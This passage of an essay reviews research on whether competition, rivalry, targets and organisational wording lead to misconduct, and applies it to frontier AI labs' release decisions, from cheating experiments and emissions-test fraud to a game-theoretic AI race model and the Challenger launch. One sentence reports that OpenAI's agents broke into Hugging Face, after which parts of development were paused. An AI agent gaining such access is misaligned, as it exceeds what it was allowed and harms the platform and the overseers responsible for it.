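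Cheng and colleagues then tested time pressure directly in a preregistered experiment with 764 people in China. Participants rolled a die on their phones and reported the number for money, with either a 13-second limit or no limit. Some believed that a higher report would reduce another player's pay, while others believed they were playing alone. Overall, 27% cheated under time pressure and 25% without it, which is not a significant difference.

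The experiment is less decisive than it looks. Among people who played alone, and so had only an abstract victim, time pressure raised the odds of cheating by 17%, but the confidence interval ran from 28% lower to 90% higher, and the 46% that Köbis and colleagues estimated is well within it. Participants may also have suspected that the app recorded their rolls, as it did. The result still shows that the case for a large effect is weak, and it contradicts the idea that a concrete victim makes people more honest. People cheated more when another player would lose by it (30%) than when no player would (22%). Cheng and colleagues suggest that sharing a pot may have made the task feel like a contest, in which trying to win seemed acceptable.

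Frontier release decisions take much longer than 13 seconds, and a launch date several weeks away leaves plenty of time to think about right and wrong. But a fixed date can still cut testing short, and that is a better reason than these experiments to allow extra time in a launch schedule.

### Targets

A target divides results into successes and failures, so a tiny shortfall can count as much as a large one. In *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*, Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004) studied how 154 students responded to targets in a word game. In each of seven rounds, the students had one minute to make words from seven letters. The experimenters asked one group to do their best, gave another a goal of nine words a round, and gave a third the same goal plus $2 for each round in which they reached it. Nine words was a difficult goal that only about a tenth of the students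 in a pilot study had reached.

The students then checked their own words with a dictionary and reported in which rounds they had reached nine. They submitted their words and their reports in separate boxes, without names. Each student had unknowingly received one unique set of letters, which let the experimenters match the student's words to the report.

| False claims of nine words | Do your best | Goal only | Goal with $2 |
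|---|---|---|---|
| Students who made at least one | 10.5% | 22.7% | 30.2% |
| Rounds with eight valid words in which students made one | 4 of 27 (15%) | 10 of 29 (34%) | 16 of 33 (48%) |

Students with a goal made far more false claims than students who were only told to do their best, and they were most likely to make one when they had missed the goal by one word. Some of these claims were probably honest mistakes about whether a word was valid, but students without a goal could make such mistakes too. The money seemed to strengthen the goal's effect, though the difference between the two goal groups was not significant.

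Schweitzer and colleagues used one-sided tests, which test only for a difference in the predicted direction and make significance easier to reach. With two-sided tests, the increase in false claims is still significant for the paid goal but not for the unpaid one. The near-miss figures also count rounds rather than people, so a few dishonest students could account for many of those rounds. A larger preregistered experiment would better show how strong the effect is.

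These students probably knew they were overstating their results. Schweitzer and colleagues reasoned that careless people would make mistakes in both directions, but students with goals overstated their results more often than they understated them. The students also seemed to want an excuse for taking money. Those in the paid group held the cash in an envelope and could have kept all of it, but only one took money for a round without claiming to have reached that round's goal, and that student took an extra $1. Rounding eight words up to nine seems to have been easier to justify than taking the money without a claim. Their behavior looks more like Bandura's moral disengagement than ethical fading.

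*Goals Gone Wild*, by Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues, argues more broadly that goals narrow people's focus as well as encouraging misconduct. The word game could not test whether a goal makes people overlook harm to others, because nothing in it put anyone else at risk. Its findings are more relevant to how teams report their own results. A team whose model narrowly fails a safety test is in much the same position as a student with eight words, especially if the team also marks the test. Schweitzer and colleagues expected goals to do less damage where other people can see how someone performed.

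### Rivals

*Whatever it takes* (Kilduff, Galinsky and colleagues, 2016) defines rivalry as a relationship in which beating a particular opponent matters more to someone than the prize alone would explain. Rivalry tends to develop between competitors who are similar, meet repeatedly and have had close contests. The leading AI labs fit this description well, since they sell similar products, recruit from the same pool of researchers and repeatedly overtake one another on the same benchmarks.

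Kilduff and colleagues examined 2,788 matches in Serie A, Italy's top football league, between 2002 and 2009. They counted teams from the same city as rivals and used yellow and red cards to measure misconduct. Referees gave an average of 6.03 yellow cards in matches between rivals and 4.25 in other matches (d = 0.91). Red cards averaged 0.50 and 0.33, respectively. The differences remained after the researchers accounted for how close the teams were in the league, the size of the crowd, the stage of the season and how readily each referee gave cards.

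Referees may be stricter in matches where they expect trouble, and one bad foul can provoke another. A player who loses his temper in a local derby is also very different from an executive who spends several weeks considering a launch. Kilduff and colleagues therefore ran experiments as well. In one, 70 students at Ohio State University did an online task with a supposed student from either the University of Michigan, Ohio State's great sporting rival, or Berkeley or Virginia, which have a similar academic standing. Another experiment involved deceitful opening statements in a business negotiation. Across the experiments, people were more deceptive towards rivals and more willing to use unethical negotiating tactics against them.

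Their explanation is that competing with a rival puts people's self-esteem and status at stake, so they concentrate on outperforming the rival and pay less attention to other concerns, including whether their methods are ethical. This is close to ethical fading, but the evidence for it is a statistical analysis of how these attitudes correlate, which has the same weakness as Kouchaki and colleagues' analysis of money cues.

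Rivalry also makes people take more risks, according to *Going for it on fourth down* (2018), which combined archival data with a laboratory experiment. Other kinds of threat sometimes make people retreat to cautious, familiar strategies. The study traced the extra risk-taking partly to physical arousal and partly to "promotion focus", which means concentrating on what one could achieve rather than on what could go wrong. If that is right, a team racing a rival may take risks because it is excited about winning, even if it has little fear of losing.

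In Kilduff and colleagues' research, the misconduct was mostly aimed at rivals who had also chosen to compete, whereas releasing a dangerous AI model would mainly hurt people who had no part in the contest. Someone who feels entitled to deceive a rival may still be careful with strangers, and the football records and deception tasks do not test whether rivalry makes people careless about third parties. The research on risk-taking is more relevant, because a company that takes a risk to beat its rival can expose everyone else to that risk.

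### Competition in general

Research on competition without a history of rivalry has produced conflicting results. Kilduff and colleagues describe a business simulation in which students paid more illegal kickbacks when the experimenters made them compete. They also describe a survey in which salespeople who saw their markets as more competitive were less inclined to behave unethically.

The best-known experiment is by Falk and Szech (2013), who let people earn money by allowing a mouse to die. More people gave up the money to save the mouse when they decided alone than when they traded in a market. Falk and Szech took this as evidence that markets erode moral values. Later studies with other designs have questioned both how robust the finding is and what it means. The result is hard to attribute to competition alone, because a market also shows people what others are willing to do and can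 suggest that somebody else will make the deal if they refuse. A trader who reasons that way knows the mouse will die, so the reasoning is closer to a lab's strategic racing than to ethical fading.

In *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) addressed the variety of designs by running many of them at once. They invited research teams to design an online experiment on whether competition affects moral behaviour, with one group that competed and one that did not. They randomly selected 50 of the 95 designs submitted, and 45 teams delivered a working experiment. The organisers then randomly assigned 18,123 people to the 45 designs, about 400 to each, and included every result to prevent selective reporting.

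The teams interpreted the question very differently. In one experiment, people reported how many puzzles they had solved, and those in the competing group earned a bonus if they claimed more than another participant. In another, people competed for a £10 prize by moving sliders to the middle of a bar, then chose how much of a separate 50 pence to give to charity. A third gave people symbolic medals for their rank in a group and then let them raise or lower the other members' pay.

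On average, competition made behaviour slightly worse (d = −0.086, confidence interval −0.144 to −0.027). At that size, about 53% of the people who did not compete would behave better than the average competitor. In four designs, dropout rates differed between the two groups, which can distort a comparison. The estimate for the other 41 designs was −0.066.

The average conceals large differences between designs. Results always vary somewhat by chance, but these varied by more than chance could explain, so competition must have had different effects in different experiments. Huber and colleagues estimated the standard deviation of the true effects at 0.169, about twice the size of the average effect. If the true effects follow a bell curve, about 95% of them lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the average:

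−0.086 ± 1.96 × 0.169, or from about −0.42 to +0.25.

If another team designed a new experiment of this kind, its true effect would therefore probably lie between moderate harm and a small benefit. Zero is about half a standard deviation above the average (0.086 ÷ 0.169 = 0.51), and roughly 70% of a bell curve lies below that point, so competition would worsen behaviour in about 70% of designs and improve it in the rest. By the same calculation, about a quarter of designs would show harm with a d of at least 0.2, and about one in twenty would show a benefit that large.

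This is a reason to be careful with every experiment that used only one task. A very large sample removes the chance variation between participants, but it does not show what would have happened in a different task. Huber and colleagues calculate that even an enormous study with a single design could reliably detect an average effect only if it were about 0.30 or larger, more than three times the one they found. The results from the mouse market and the word game may each be accurate for the situation tested but a poor guide to others.

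Before the data came in, each team anonymously rated the quality of ten of the other designs. The lower-rated half showed some evidence that competition did harm, while the higher-rated half showed no clear effect. This weakens the case against competition a little, but it does not show that good designs produce smaller effects, because each half contained only about half the data and the ratings did not predict the results across all 45 designs.

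Huber and colleagues also tried to find out which features of a design mattered. In 26 of the 45 designs, behaving badly helped people win, much as skipping a safety test can help a lab launch first. Competition was not clearly more harmful in those designs, though the comparison could have missed a moderate difference. Nearly all of the variation remained unexplained, so we can't tell where in the range a release decision would fall. It could even fall outside the range, because the participants competed against strangers for small sums, while a frontier lab has far more at stake and knows who its rivals are.

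## Competition and misconduct in real industries

Economists have also studied competition among organisations that can lose real customers, usually by comparing places with many rivals to places with few. Several of these studies are about people whose job is to assess something honestly, such as a car's exhaust, a patient's illness or a borrower's finances. A lab that tests its own model before launch is in a similar position.

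### Emissions tests in New York

New York State requires cars to pass an emissions test at licensed private stations, most of which also repair cars. The state fixes the price of a test, so stations cannot compete on price, but they can attract drivers by passing cars that should fail. This pleases the drivers, who come back for repairs, but exposes other people to the exhaust. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same station the next year.

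In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) analysed 28 million vehicle tests from 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010. They counted each station's rivals within 0.2 miles and adjusted for neighbourhood and for each car's model, age and mileage. The pass rate was 0.089 percentage points higher for each additional rival. Only 7% of cars failed, so this increase equals a little over 1% of the cars that would otherwise fail. The increase for the first rival seemed to be about three times as large. Bennett and colleagues estimate that at least 39,000 more tests would have ended in failure if no station had had a rival within 0.2 miles.

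They also found signs of how stations cheated. A mechanic can erase the fault codes in a car's computer before a test, but this also resets the computer's self-checks, and a car with too many unfinished checks fails. The rules allowed two unfinished checks in cars from model years 1996 to 2000 but only one in newer cars, so the trick was harder to use on newer cars. Each additional rival raised the pass rate by about 0.25 percentage points among the older cars and had almost no effect among the newer ones. Differences between neighbourhoods that had nothing to do with cheating would be unlikely to produce this gap between older and newer cars.

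Stations were more lenient where they had more to gain. Competition did not raise pass rates for luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch stations. Each rival raised the pass rate by about 0.29 points at newly opened stations, which had few regular customers, and by 0.07 points at established ones.

As a further check, Bennett and colleagues looked at 442 stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, and so had no customers to lose. Pass rates at these stations fell rather than rose, by about 0.8 points for each nearby station, a much larger effect that competition cannot explain. Crowded areas may therefore differ in ways that the adjustments missed, and Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove competition caused the leniency.

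A mechanic who erases a fault code so that a car passes its emissions test knows the result is false, but may or may not think about the pollution. Favouring customers who might leave suggests that stations calculate, but they would also do so if they saw the decision only as a business one. The pattern makes carelessness unlikely, but it does not show whether the stations weighed the harm to other people or never thought about it.

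### Liver transplants

More than 2,000 people a year were dying in the United States while waiting for a liver. Until March 2002, patients in intensive care had priority over everyone else on the local waiting list, so a transplant centre could move a patient up by admitting them to intensive care. After that, priority depended on a severity score calculated from blood tests, which are much harder to manipulate.

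*Gaming the Liver Transplant Market* (Snyder, 2010) compared the year before the change with the year after it in 50 areas, 23 of which had only one transplant centre. More than 5,000 transplants took place in each year.

| | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Transplant patients who came from intensive care, areas with one centre | 13.8% | 10.4% |
| Transplant patients who came from intensive care, areas with several centres | 26.8% | 14.1% |
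| Average severity score of those in intensive care, areas with one centre | 29.4 | 30.7 |
| Average severity score of those in intensive care, areas with several centres | 26.0 | 31.3 |

In areas with several centres, the share of patients coming from intensive care almost halved, even though transplant patients nationwide were getting sicker. Those still in intensive care were also much sicker than before, which suggests that centres had been admitting people who did not need intensive care. According to press reports that Snyder cites, some of the University of Illinois's intensive-care patients spent weekends at home, and one was at a restaurant when a liver became available. The university later paid $2 million over the abuse.

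*Does competition for transplantable hearts encourage 'gaming' of the waiting list?* (Scanlon et al., 2004) similarly found that heart transplant centres facing more competition listed more of their patients in the most urgent category. The link was no longer statistically significant after clearer rules came in.

Snyder found no sign that this kept livers from the sickest patients. Competing centres all seem to have moved their own sickest patients up, so their efforts largely cancelled out but still wasted intensive care. Snyder warns against concluding that competition caused the behaviour, because the number of centres in an area was not random.

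The doctors probably knew they were exaggerating. Intensive-care admissions fell abruptly when the rule changed, which suggests that the centres could already tell who needed to be there. Doctors who refused to exaggerate would have put their own patients behind those whose doctors did, so those who exaggerated may have seen it as a duty to their patients. This is closer to strategic racing than to fading, though the doctors may have found it harder to keep in mind the strangers on other centres' lists.

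### Credit ratings

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, and the borrower usually pays for the rating. Two agencies, Moody's and S&P, dominated the business until a third, Fitch, became a serious competitor. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, found that Moody's and S&P issued higher ratings as competition from Fitch increased. Their ratings also became less closely related to the interest rates investors demanded and worse at predicting which borrowers would default.

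Higher ratings alone could mean that borrowers had become safer, but that would not explain the loss of accuracy. Still, the changes only coincided with Fitch's growth, and Fitch may have grown most in industries that were becoming harder to rate.

Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* quotes a warning from within the industry that the market in some sectors "actually penalizes quality" and that unchecked competition of this kind could endanger the whole financial system. At least some people in the business saw the danger, though an analyst working on one bond at a time might not have.

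### When competition helps

Competition can also make companies treat their customers better. Bennett and colleagues cite studies in which supermarkets and car dealers with more rivals kept more goods in stock, and others that link competition to more punctual service and better health outcomes. The evidence is mixed, since some factories and retailers held less stock when they faced more competition.

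Customers can usually tell when a shelf is empty or a delivery is late, and they can go elsewhere. In the emissions, transplant and credit rating cases, the customer or patient benefited from the false assessment and other people were harmed. Competition may therefore push AI companies to fix problems that bother their users, such as unreliable answers, while discouraging them from delaying a launch to protect people other than their users. One possible remedy is to stop organisations from choosing and paying their own inspectors, an approach researchers tried with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

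The kind of ethical dilemma may also matter. In a theoretical model, Thanassoulis (2022) found that markets with many small firms are not vulnerable to misconduct if the dilemma provokes an emotional response. This fits the experiment in which empathy for the other player removed the effect of a business label.

### Strategic racing as a rival explanation

The emissions, transplant and credit rating studies recorded what people did, but not what they were thinking. They are better evidence that competition can worsen conduct than that ethical fading occurred, because organisations fully aware of the harm could have produced the same figures through strategic racing.

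*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), a Toulouse School of Economics paper, models when racing leads companies to release AI too early. In the model, two identical companies each choose whether to release a product now or wait one period. Each product has a known chance of being unsafe. A safe product makes a profit, while an unsafe one causes a catastrophe, and its maker pays for only part of the damage.

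In the model, a company that releases early finds out whether its product is safe and withdraws it if not. A company that waits can test its product privately, though the test may miss a danger. If only one company releases early and its product is safe, it keeps more than half of the market when the other company enters. The model also assumes that if one product is unsafe, the other is more likely to be unsafe too, because AI companies use similar methods.

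In the simplest version, the test never misses a danger, so a company learns nothing from an early release that it could not learn by waiting. The only reason to go first is to gain market share. Suppose that a safe product with the whole market earns $1 billion per period, that each product has a 10% chance of being unsafe, and that an unsafe product costs its maker $9.5 billion. These figures are invented, but the reasoning follows the model. A company that releases early on its own can expect to make, in the first period,

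0.9 × $1 billion − 0.1 × $9.5 billion = −$50 million.

If both release early, they share the market and the liability, and each can expect to lose $25 million. If they could make a binding agreement, they would both wait.

Going first can still pay off in the second period. If both products are safe, the companies compete for customers, and the one that released first has an advantage. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two risks, the chance that both products are safe is

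0.9² + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 85.5%.

If the first company keeps 60% of the market instead of 50%, its lead is worth 0.855 × 0.1 × $1 billion, or about $86 million. The table shows how much a company gains by releasing early instead of waiting, depending on the size of that lead.

| Market share the first company keeps | Value of the lead | Gain if the rival waits | Gain if the rival releases early | Outcome |
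|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $86m | $36m | $61m | Both release early |
| 55% | $43m | −$7m | $18m | Both release early or both wait |
| 52% | $17m | −$33m | −$8m | Both wait |

At 60%, each company does better by releasing early, whatever the other does. But if both release early, neither gets a lead, and each is $25 million worse off than if both had waited. If the total damage from an unsafe product were $100 billion, their race would also cause $10 billion of expected harm that testing would have prevented.

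At 55%, neither company wants to release early alone, but each will if it expects the other to. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by "fear of missing out", though the companies need not feel fear, because releasing early is the more profitable response. A false rumour about a rival's launch date could start such a race.

A race is more likely when the first company gets a larger lead. It is also more likely when the two products' risks are more closely correlated, because both products are then more likely to be safe and end up competing. When tests are unreliable, each company may instead wait for the other to try its product on the public first, so fewer products come out early than would be best for the two companies together. If the risk is high enough, neither company releases early, whether they compete or cooperate.

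The companies in this model are always aware of the risk, so a premature release does not require ethical fading. They ignore any harm they will not have to pay for, as people in a business frame might, and the model does not explain why. But racing does not depend on their ignoring this harm. Choi and colleagues show that competition could still make companies release too early even if the law made them pay enough that two cooperating companies would choose what is best for society.

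The model also assumes that both companies know the size of the risk, that withdrawing a product stops the harm, and that they cannot spend more on safety. But a company that lets people download its AI model cannot take back the copies. The value of going first is also uncertain, because the leading labs often overtake one another. Executives who overestimate that value could start a race that is not in their interest, and the research on rivalry suggests one reason they might overestimate it.

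### What lab staff acknowledge

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) reported more than 1,200 signatures, including those of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Willison gives a later count of 1,324. The signatories wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI development. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace, but did not call for an immediate slowdown.

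Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes a situation in which no lab can risk slowing down alone. Antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, may also make it harder for labs to slow down together. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that companies may avoid working together on safety for fear of breaking this law.

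The statement shows that many people at the labs, including some of the most senior, are aware of both the danger and the pressure. But Mowshowitz quotes a count in which about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's signed it, so it provides little evidence about most employees. It also concerns AI development as a whole, so somebody could sign it in July and still overlook a particular harm at a launch meeting in October, as in the three-phase account.

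Labs can also slow down alone to some extent. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A company that says "we can't slow down alone" may therefore mean that slowing down would be expensive, and the claim can be an excuse as well as a calculation.

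### Telling fading and racing apart

Easy precautions that do not delay a launch can help show whether a lab still recognizes the risk. A lab that knows the risk and decides to race still has reason to limit the damage, so it should prepare a way to withdraw the model and watch for misuse. A lab that no longer sees the harm may skip even these steps.

A lab could also give randomly chosen teams an independent estimate of the harm just before they decide on a release. This should lead to more delays among teams that had stopped considering the harm, but make little difference to teams racing competitors unless the estimate is much higher than their own.

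Reliable news that a rival has postponed its launch should make a racing team more willing to wait. But a team that sees the release as a business decision might also wait, because it would now lose fewer customers by delaying. How the team uses the extra weeks is more informative. If it finishes the safety tests, it was probably aware of the risk all along. If it only adds features, it may have lost sight of the harm.

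Studying products with no close rival would also help distinguish ethical fading from racing. A revenue target or a fixed launch date can draw attention away from harm even without competition, so fading could still lead a team to skip tests. Racing could lead the team to skip them only if it expected a competitor to appear soon.

Finally, a racing lab should welcome an enforceable rule that also binds its rivals, as the people who signed the July statement seem to. A lab that has lost sight of the harm would see the rule mainly as a burden. But a lab gives up little by supporting such rules publicly, and a leading lab may favor a rule because it would hold back the companies trying to catch up. Support for a specific rule that would delay the lab's own next launch would be more convincing.

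## Wording, small steps and divided responsibility inside organisations

Much of the evidence that could distinguish fading from racing is in a company's internal documents. Experiments on fading usually last less than an hour, whereas a release takes months and involves several teams. In that time, staff can start describing a danger in blander terms, accept slightly more of it with each new model, and spread the decision over so many people that nobody is responsible for all of it.

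### Naming the procedure instead of the harm

US Army officers have to confirm that their units have completed every mandatory task, even when there is no time to do them all. In 2002, company commanders had to fit 297 days of required training into 256 available days. For *Lying to Ourselves* (2015), Wong and Gerras, both retired officers working at the US Army War College, asked scores of captains, majors, former commanders and Pentagon staff how officers coped.

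Some officers at first insisted that they had never submitted a false report. After about 20 minutes, they would begin to hint otherwise, and eventually they would use phrases such as "fudging", "massaging" and "checking the box". One captain described squads in which the smartest soldier took an online course nine times, once for each member. Another had reported for months that 90% of the unit's vehicles were ready, knowing that they would all break down if anyone had to move them.

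Wong and Gerras argue that euphemisms and repetition both encourage ethical fading among officers. "Checking the box" describes what an officer does to a form, but leaves out that the statement on it is false and that somebody may rely on it. Some officers went further and called false reporting "prioritizing" or "accepting prudent risk", which makes it sound like good leadership. An officer may feel uneasy about the first false signature, but after many, signing becomes just a way to get through the bureaucracy. Distance also seems to make lying easier, since officers who would hate to lie to a superior's face are more comfortable ticking a box on a checklist.

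The people who received the reports were rarely fooled. "Nobody believes the data," one Pentagon staff officer told the researchers. That made it easier for everyone to see the false reports as harmless, but officers disagreed about which reports were trivial. Some saw no need to report an accidental gunshot, while others considered such a shot a serious breach of discipline.

Wong and Gerras give no figures for how common any of this is, so their claim that most officers routinely lie goes further than their evidence. The officers may have denied lying at first because they had stopped thinking of these reports as lies, which would fit fading, or because they hesitated to confess to strangers. Some clearly knew what they were doing. One captain falsified a report on how close a lieutenant had stood to a bomb blast, so that nobody would order an evacuation for a possible brain injury. The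 captain had considered the risk to the lieutenant but decided that leaving the platoon without a leader was worse, because soldiers might have died. Officers may also start using euphemisms only after they have lied, as a way to talk about it, in which case banning the euphemisms would change little.

Dennis Gioia's account of the Ford Pinto shows how procedural terms can keep people from seeing a case as an ethical one even when the harm is visible. Gioia coordinated vehicle recalls at Ford in the early 1970s and later became a management professor. In a 1992 article, he described overseeing about 100 recall campaigns while new files kept arriving. To cope, he checked each file for a pattern of frequent failures and a cause that engineers could trace, such as a broken part.

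The early reports of Pintos catching fire after low-speed rear-end collisions showed neither. Then Gioia saw a burnt-out Pinto at a company depot, and it disturbed him enough to raise the case with his colleagues. They discussed whether it met the usual criteria and voted against a recall, and Gioia voted with them. He wrote that he would have seen a recall as an ethical obligation before he joined Ford, and that he saw it that way after he left, but that he saw no strong ethical side to the case while he worked there.

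Gioia had seen the wreck and noticed the harm, but he missed that the recall criteria could not settle how many people should burn before Ford acted. He may remember himself too favourably, but by his own account he drove a Pinto and later sold it to his sister, which is hard to reconcile with knowingly trading lives for money. It is also possible that he applied a reasonable rule to limited evidence, and that the choice looked unethical only once more was known.

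In an AI release, this process would show up as a finding moves between documents. A tester might report that the model gave usable instructions for attacking a water system in 4 of 50 attempts. This might become "residual cyber risk" in the summary for managers and "evaluation complete, mitigations in place" on the launch form. Each description may be accurate, but somebody who reads only the launch form can't tell who might get hurt. Shorthand alone is weak evidence of ethical fading, because specialists may know exactly what it stands for. The evidence would be stronger if the people who approved the release couldn't say, when asked that week, what event the phrase referred to. Paragraphs copied from one model's form to the next, or a dozen sign-offs within a few minutes, would resemble the Army's reports.

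### Small steps

People may also overlook a danger because it grows slowly. Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, had 76 people audit other people's guesses. In each of 16 rounds, they saw a photograph of a jar holding about $10 in pennies, along with an estimate of its contents. To approve the estimate, they had to sign a statement that they honestly believed it was within 10% of the true amount. One group saw accurate estimates for ten rounds, followed by a jump to about $14. The other saw estimates rise by about 40 cents a round until they reached $14.

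Both groups saw identical inflated estimates in the last six rounds. The gradual group approved 52% of them and the abrupt group 24%. An approver earned 4% of each approved estimate, but had a 10% chance of being checked and losing $5 if the estimate was too high. Approving a $14 estimate therefore earned 56 cents and cost 50 cents on average, so approvers stood to gain little money by knowingly signing a false statement.

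In another experiment, 74 people went through similar rounds and then made their own estimates, which earned money only if they were within 10% of the truth. The average estimate was $11.14 in the gradual group and $10.23 in the abrupt group, so the gradual group seems to have partly believed the inflated figures. They apparently failed to notice the inflation, possibly for reasons unrelated to ethics. People in the abrupt group had seen ten accurate estimates and learned what $10 in pennies looks like, while the gradual group had learned something false from the rising estimates.

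These results are no longer reliable. On Many Co-Authors, a site where Gino's co-authors describe the data behind their joint papers, Bazerman reports that Gino helped collect the data for all four experiments and that he never had the raw data. In February 2025, he added that a direct replication of a representative experiment had not confirmed the original result and that he no longer stood by the paper's claims. According to Ethics Unwrapped's *Learning from an Academic Scandal*, Gino also faces accusations of data fraud over other papers and denies wrongdoing.

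*The Slippery Slope* (Welsh, Ordóñez and colleagues, 2015) reports four experiments on how people's own cheating escalates. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* describes one in which 73 students marked their own answers to maths problems and paid themselves from an envelope. One group could take $2.50 per correct answer in all three rounds. A second group earned nothing in the first two rounds and $2.50 per correct answer in the third. For a third group, the payment rose from 25 cents to $1 and then to $2.50, and these students cheated at about twice the rate of the others.

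With only about 24 students in each group, the true difference could be much smaller or larger. Welsh and colleagues also explain the result by moral disengagement rather than fading. In their account, people find a 25-cent lie easy to excuse, and excusing it makes the next one easier to excuse. In another experiment, they prevented the cheating by having people think about risks and bad outcomes just before the opportunity to cheat.

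Bribery seems to follow a different pattern. In four experiments, *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* (Köbis and colleagues, 2017) found that people were more likely to commit severe corruption when the opportunity came all at once than when they had already engaged in minor forms. In the first experiment, with 86 students, the odds were 4.82 times as high when the opportunity was abrupt, according to Jacobs in *We Don’t Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior*. If 20% of people paid a large bribe after working up to it, that ratio would mean about 55% paid it when offered the chance directly. Yet *When Dishonesty Becomes the Default* (2025) found in six experiments that repeated transgressions can turn into continuous dishonesty, and that gradual change makes this more likely.

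These findings may differ because a person has to excuse a large bribe only once, while someone who cheats round after round needs a new excuse each time until cheating becomes a habit. Labs also release models repeatedly, so the cheating tasks are probably the better guide. They moderately support the idea that people's own small breaches make later ones easier. There is no reliable evidence here that overseers miss misconduct because it grows slowly.

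A lab's risk standard could drift if it compares each model with the previous one instead of with a fixed limit. Suppose it accepts any model whose measured risk is no more than 10% above its predecessor's. After eight releases, the risk could be about 2.14 times what it was at the start (1.1⁸), although no launch form would show an increase of more than 10%. Plotting all eight models against the original limit would reveal the drift. Another sign would be a series of exceptions, each justified by the last, especially if the later memos left out the reason for the limit. A lab may also raise a limit because it has learned that the old one was too strict, but then its files should contain the new evidence.

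### Lying together

People can also be dishonest together. *Collaborative Dishonesty* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021) combined data from 123 experimental treatments in which 10,923 people could lie to increase their group's earnings. In the most common task, one player privately rolls a die and reports the result to a partner, who then rolls another die and reports that result. If the reports match, each player earns that number of euros. Otherwise, they earn nothing. An honest pair matches about once in six rounds and earns an average of 58 cents each per round, while a pair that always claims a double six earns €6 each per round.

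This arrangement divides the lie between the players. The first can report a run of sixes without claiming any money for it, and the second merely agrees with the first player's number. Leib and colleagues found that people lied more when their partners lied and as the rounds went on. Groups also lied more when the payments were larger and when nobody outside the group was harmed by it.

Earlier experiments that Leib and colleagues cite found that people lie more when they work together than when they work alone. The reason may be loyalty more than diluted responsibility, since helping a partner is a good excuse for a lie. The players also know when they are lying, as did the bankers who misreported their coin tosses. The review included only tasks in which lying paid and carried no penalty, so its results can't show how often people would lie at a company that checks their work.

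The comparisons between tasks are also less reliable than the changes within them. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, argues that an earlier meta-analysis of dishonesty combined experiments too different to compare, and Leib and colleagues adapted that meta-analysis's measure of lying. The criticism applies to the finding about harm to outsiders, which would otherwise suggest that wording that hides the victims is especially risky when a team decides together.

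In an AI release, divided responsibility might appear as approvals that depend on one another. The security team approves a model on the assumption that the misuse team has tested it thoroughly. The misuse team assumes that monitoring after launch will catch whatever its tests missed, and an executive signs because both teams have signed. All of them may be honest, and specialists do have to divide the work. The warning sign is an unchecked assumption combined with no document in which a named person judges the risk of the release as a whole.

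### The night before the Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) investigated both the technical failure and the decision to launch. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the shuttle's solid rocket boosters, and hot gas escaped through it. The contractor Morton Thiokol made the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center managed them.

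The O-rings had never flown at a temperature below 53°F, and forecasters expected about 26°F at launch time. On the evening of January 27, Thiokol's engineers told Marshall's managers by telephone that they were worried about the cold. Roger Boisjoly explained that cold would harden an O-ring and make it seal more slowly, like pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. On the 53°F flight, gas had got past the first ring and blackened the grease. Bob Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F.

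George Hardy of Marshall replied that he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Someone pointed out that gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F, so the cold might not be the cause. Boisjoly answered that the leak on the colder flight was much worse, but when asked to quantify the danger, he said he couldn't. Thiokol then asked for five minutes to talk privately, and the discussion lasted about thirty.

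Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, kept objecting. Thompson sketched the joint on a pad in front of the managers, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot. Boisjoly later testified that no engineer in the room spoke in favour of launching. Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, said they had to make a management decision and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund and two other managers then decided in favour of launching, and one of them, Joe Kilminster, read their reasons to NASA.

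The managers were still thinking about safety, although Mason's request sounds like a business frame replacing another way of seeing the decision. By their account, they discussed whether the seal would hold, and they drew comfort from tests in which an O-ring still sealed after engineers had cut large pieces out of it.

But the standard of proof had changed. At earlier reviews, Thiokol always had to show that its boosters were ready to fly. "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready," Lund testified about that night. He said he did not realise this until several days later. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, pointed out that the engineers could never have proved that all the seals would fail, because five of them held even on the fatal flight.

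The change can reverse a decision without any new evidence. Suppose the data suggest that the chance of disaster is somewhere between 5% and 30%. The shuttle stays on the ground if engineers must show that the risk is below 1% before it can launch, but it flies if they must show that disaster is certain in order to stop it. Lund's testimony describes the closest thing to ethical fading in the record of that night, though he lost sight of the rule rather than the danger. He also had good reason to present his decision as an honest mistake.

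### Normal practice or a gamble?

NASA had known for years that the O-rings could fail. Since December 1982, it had classed them as a part with no backup whose failure could destroy the shuttle. In 1985, after a first seal failed during a flight and gas damaged the one behind it, Marshall's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, placed a formal constraint on further launches. He then waived it for six flights in a row.

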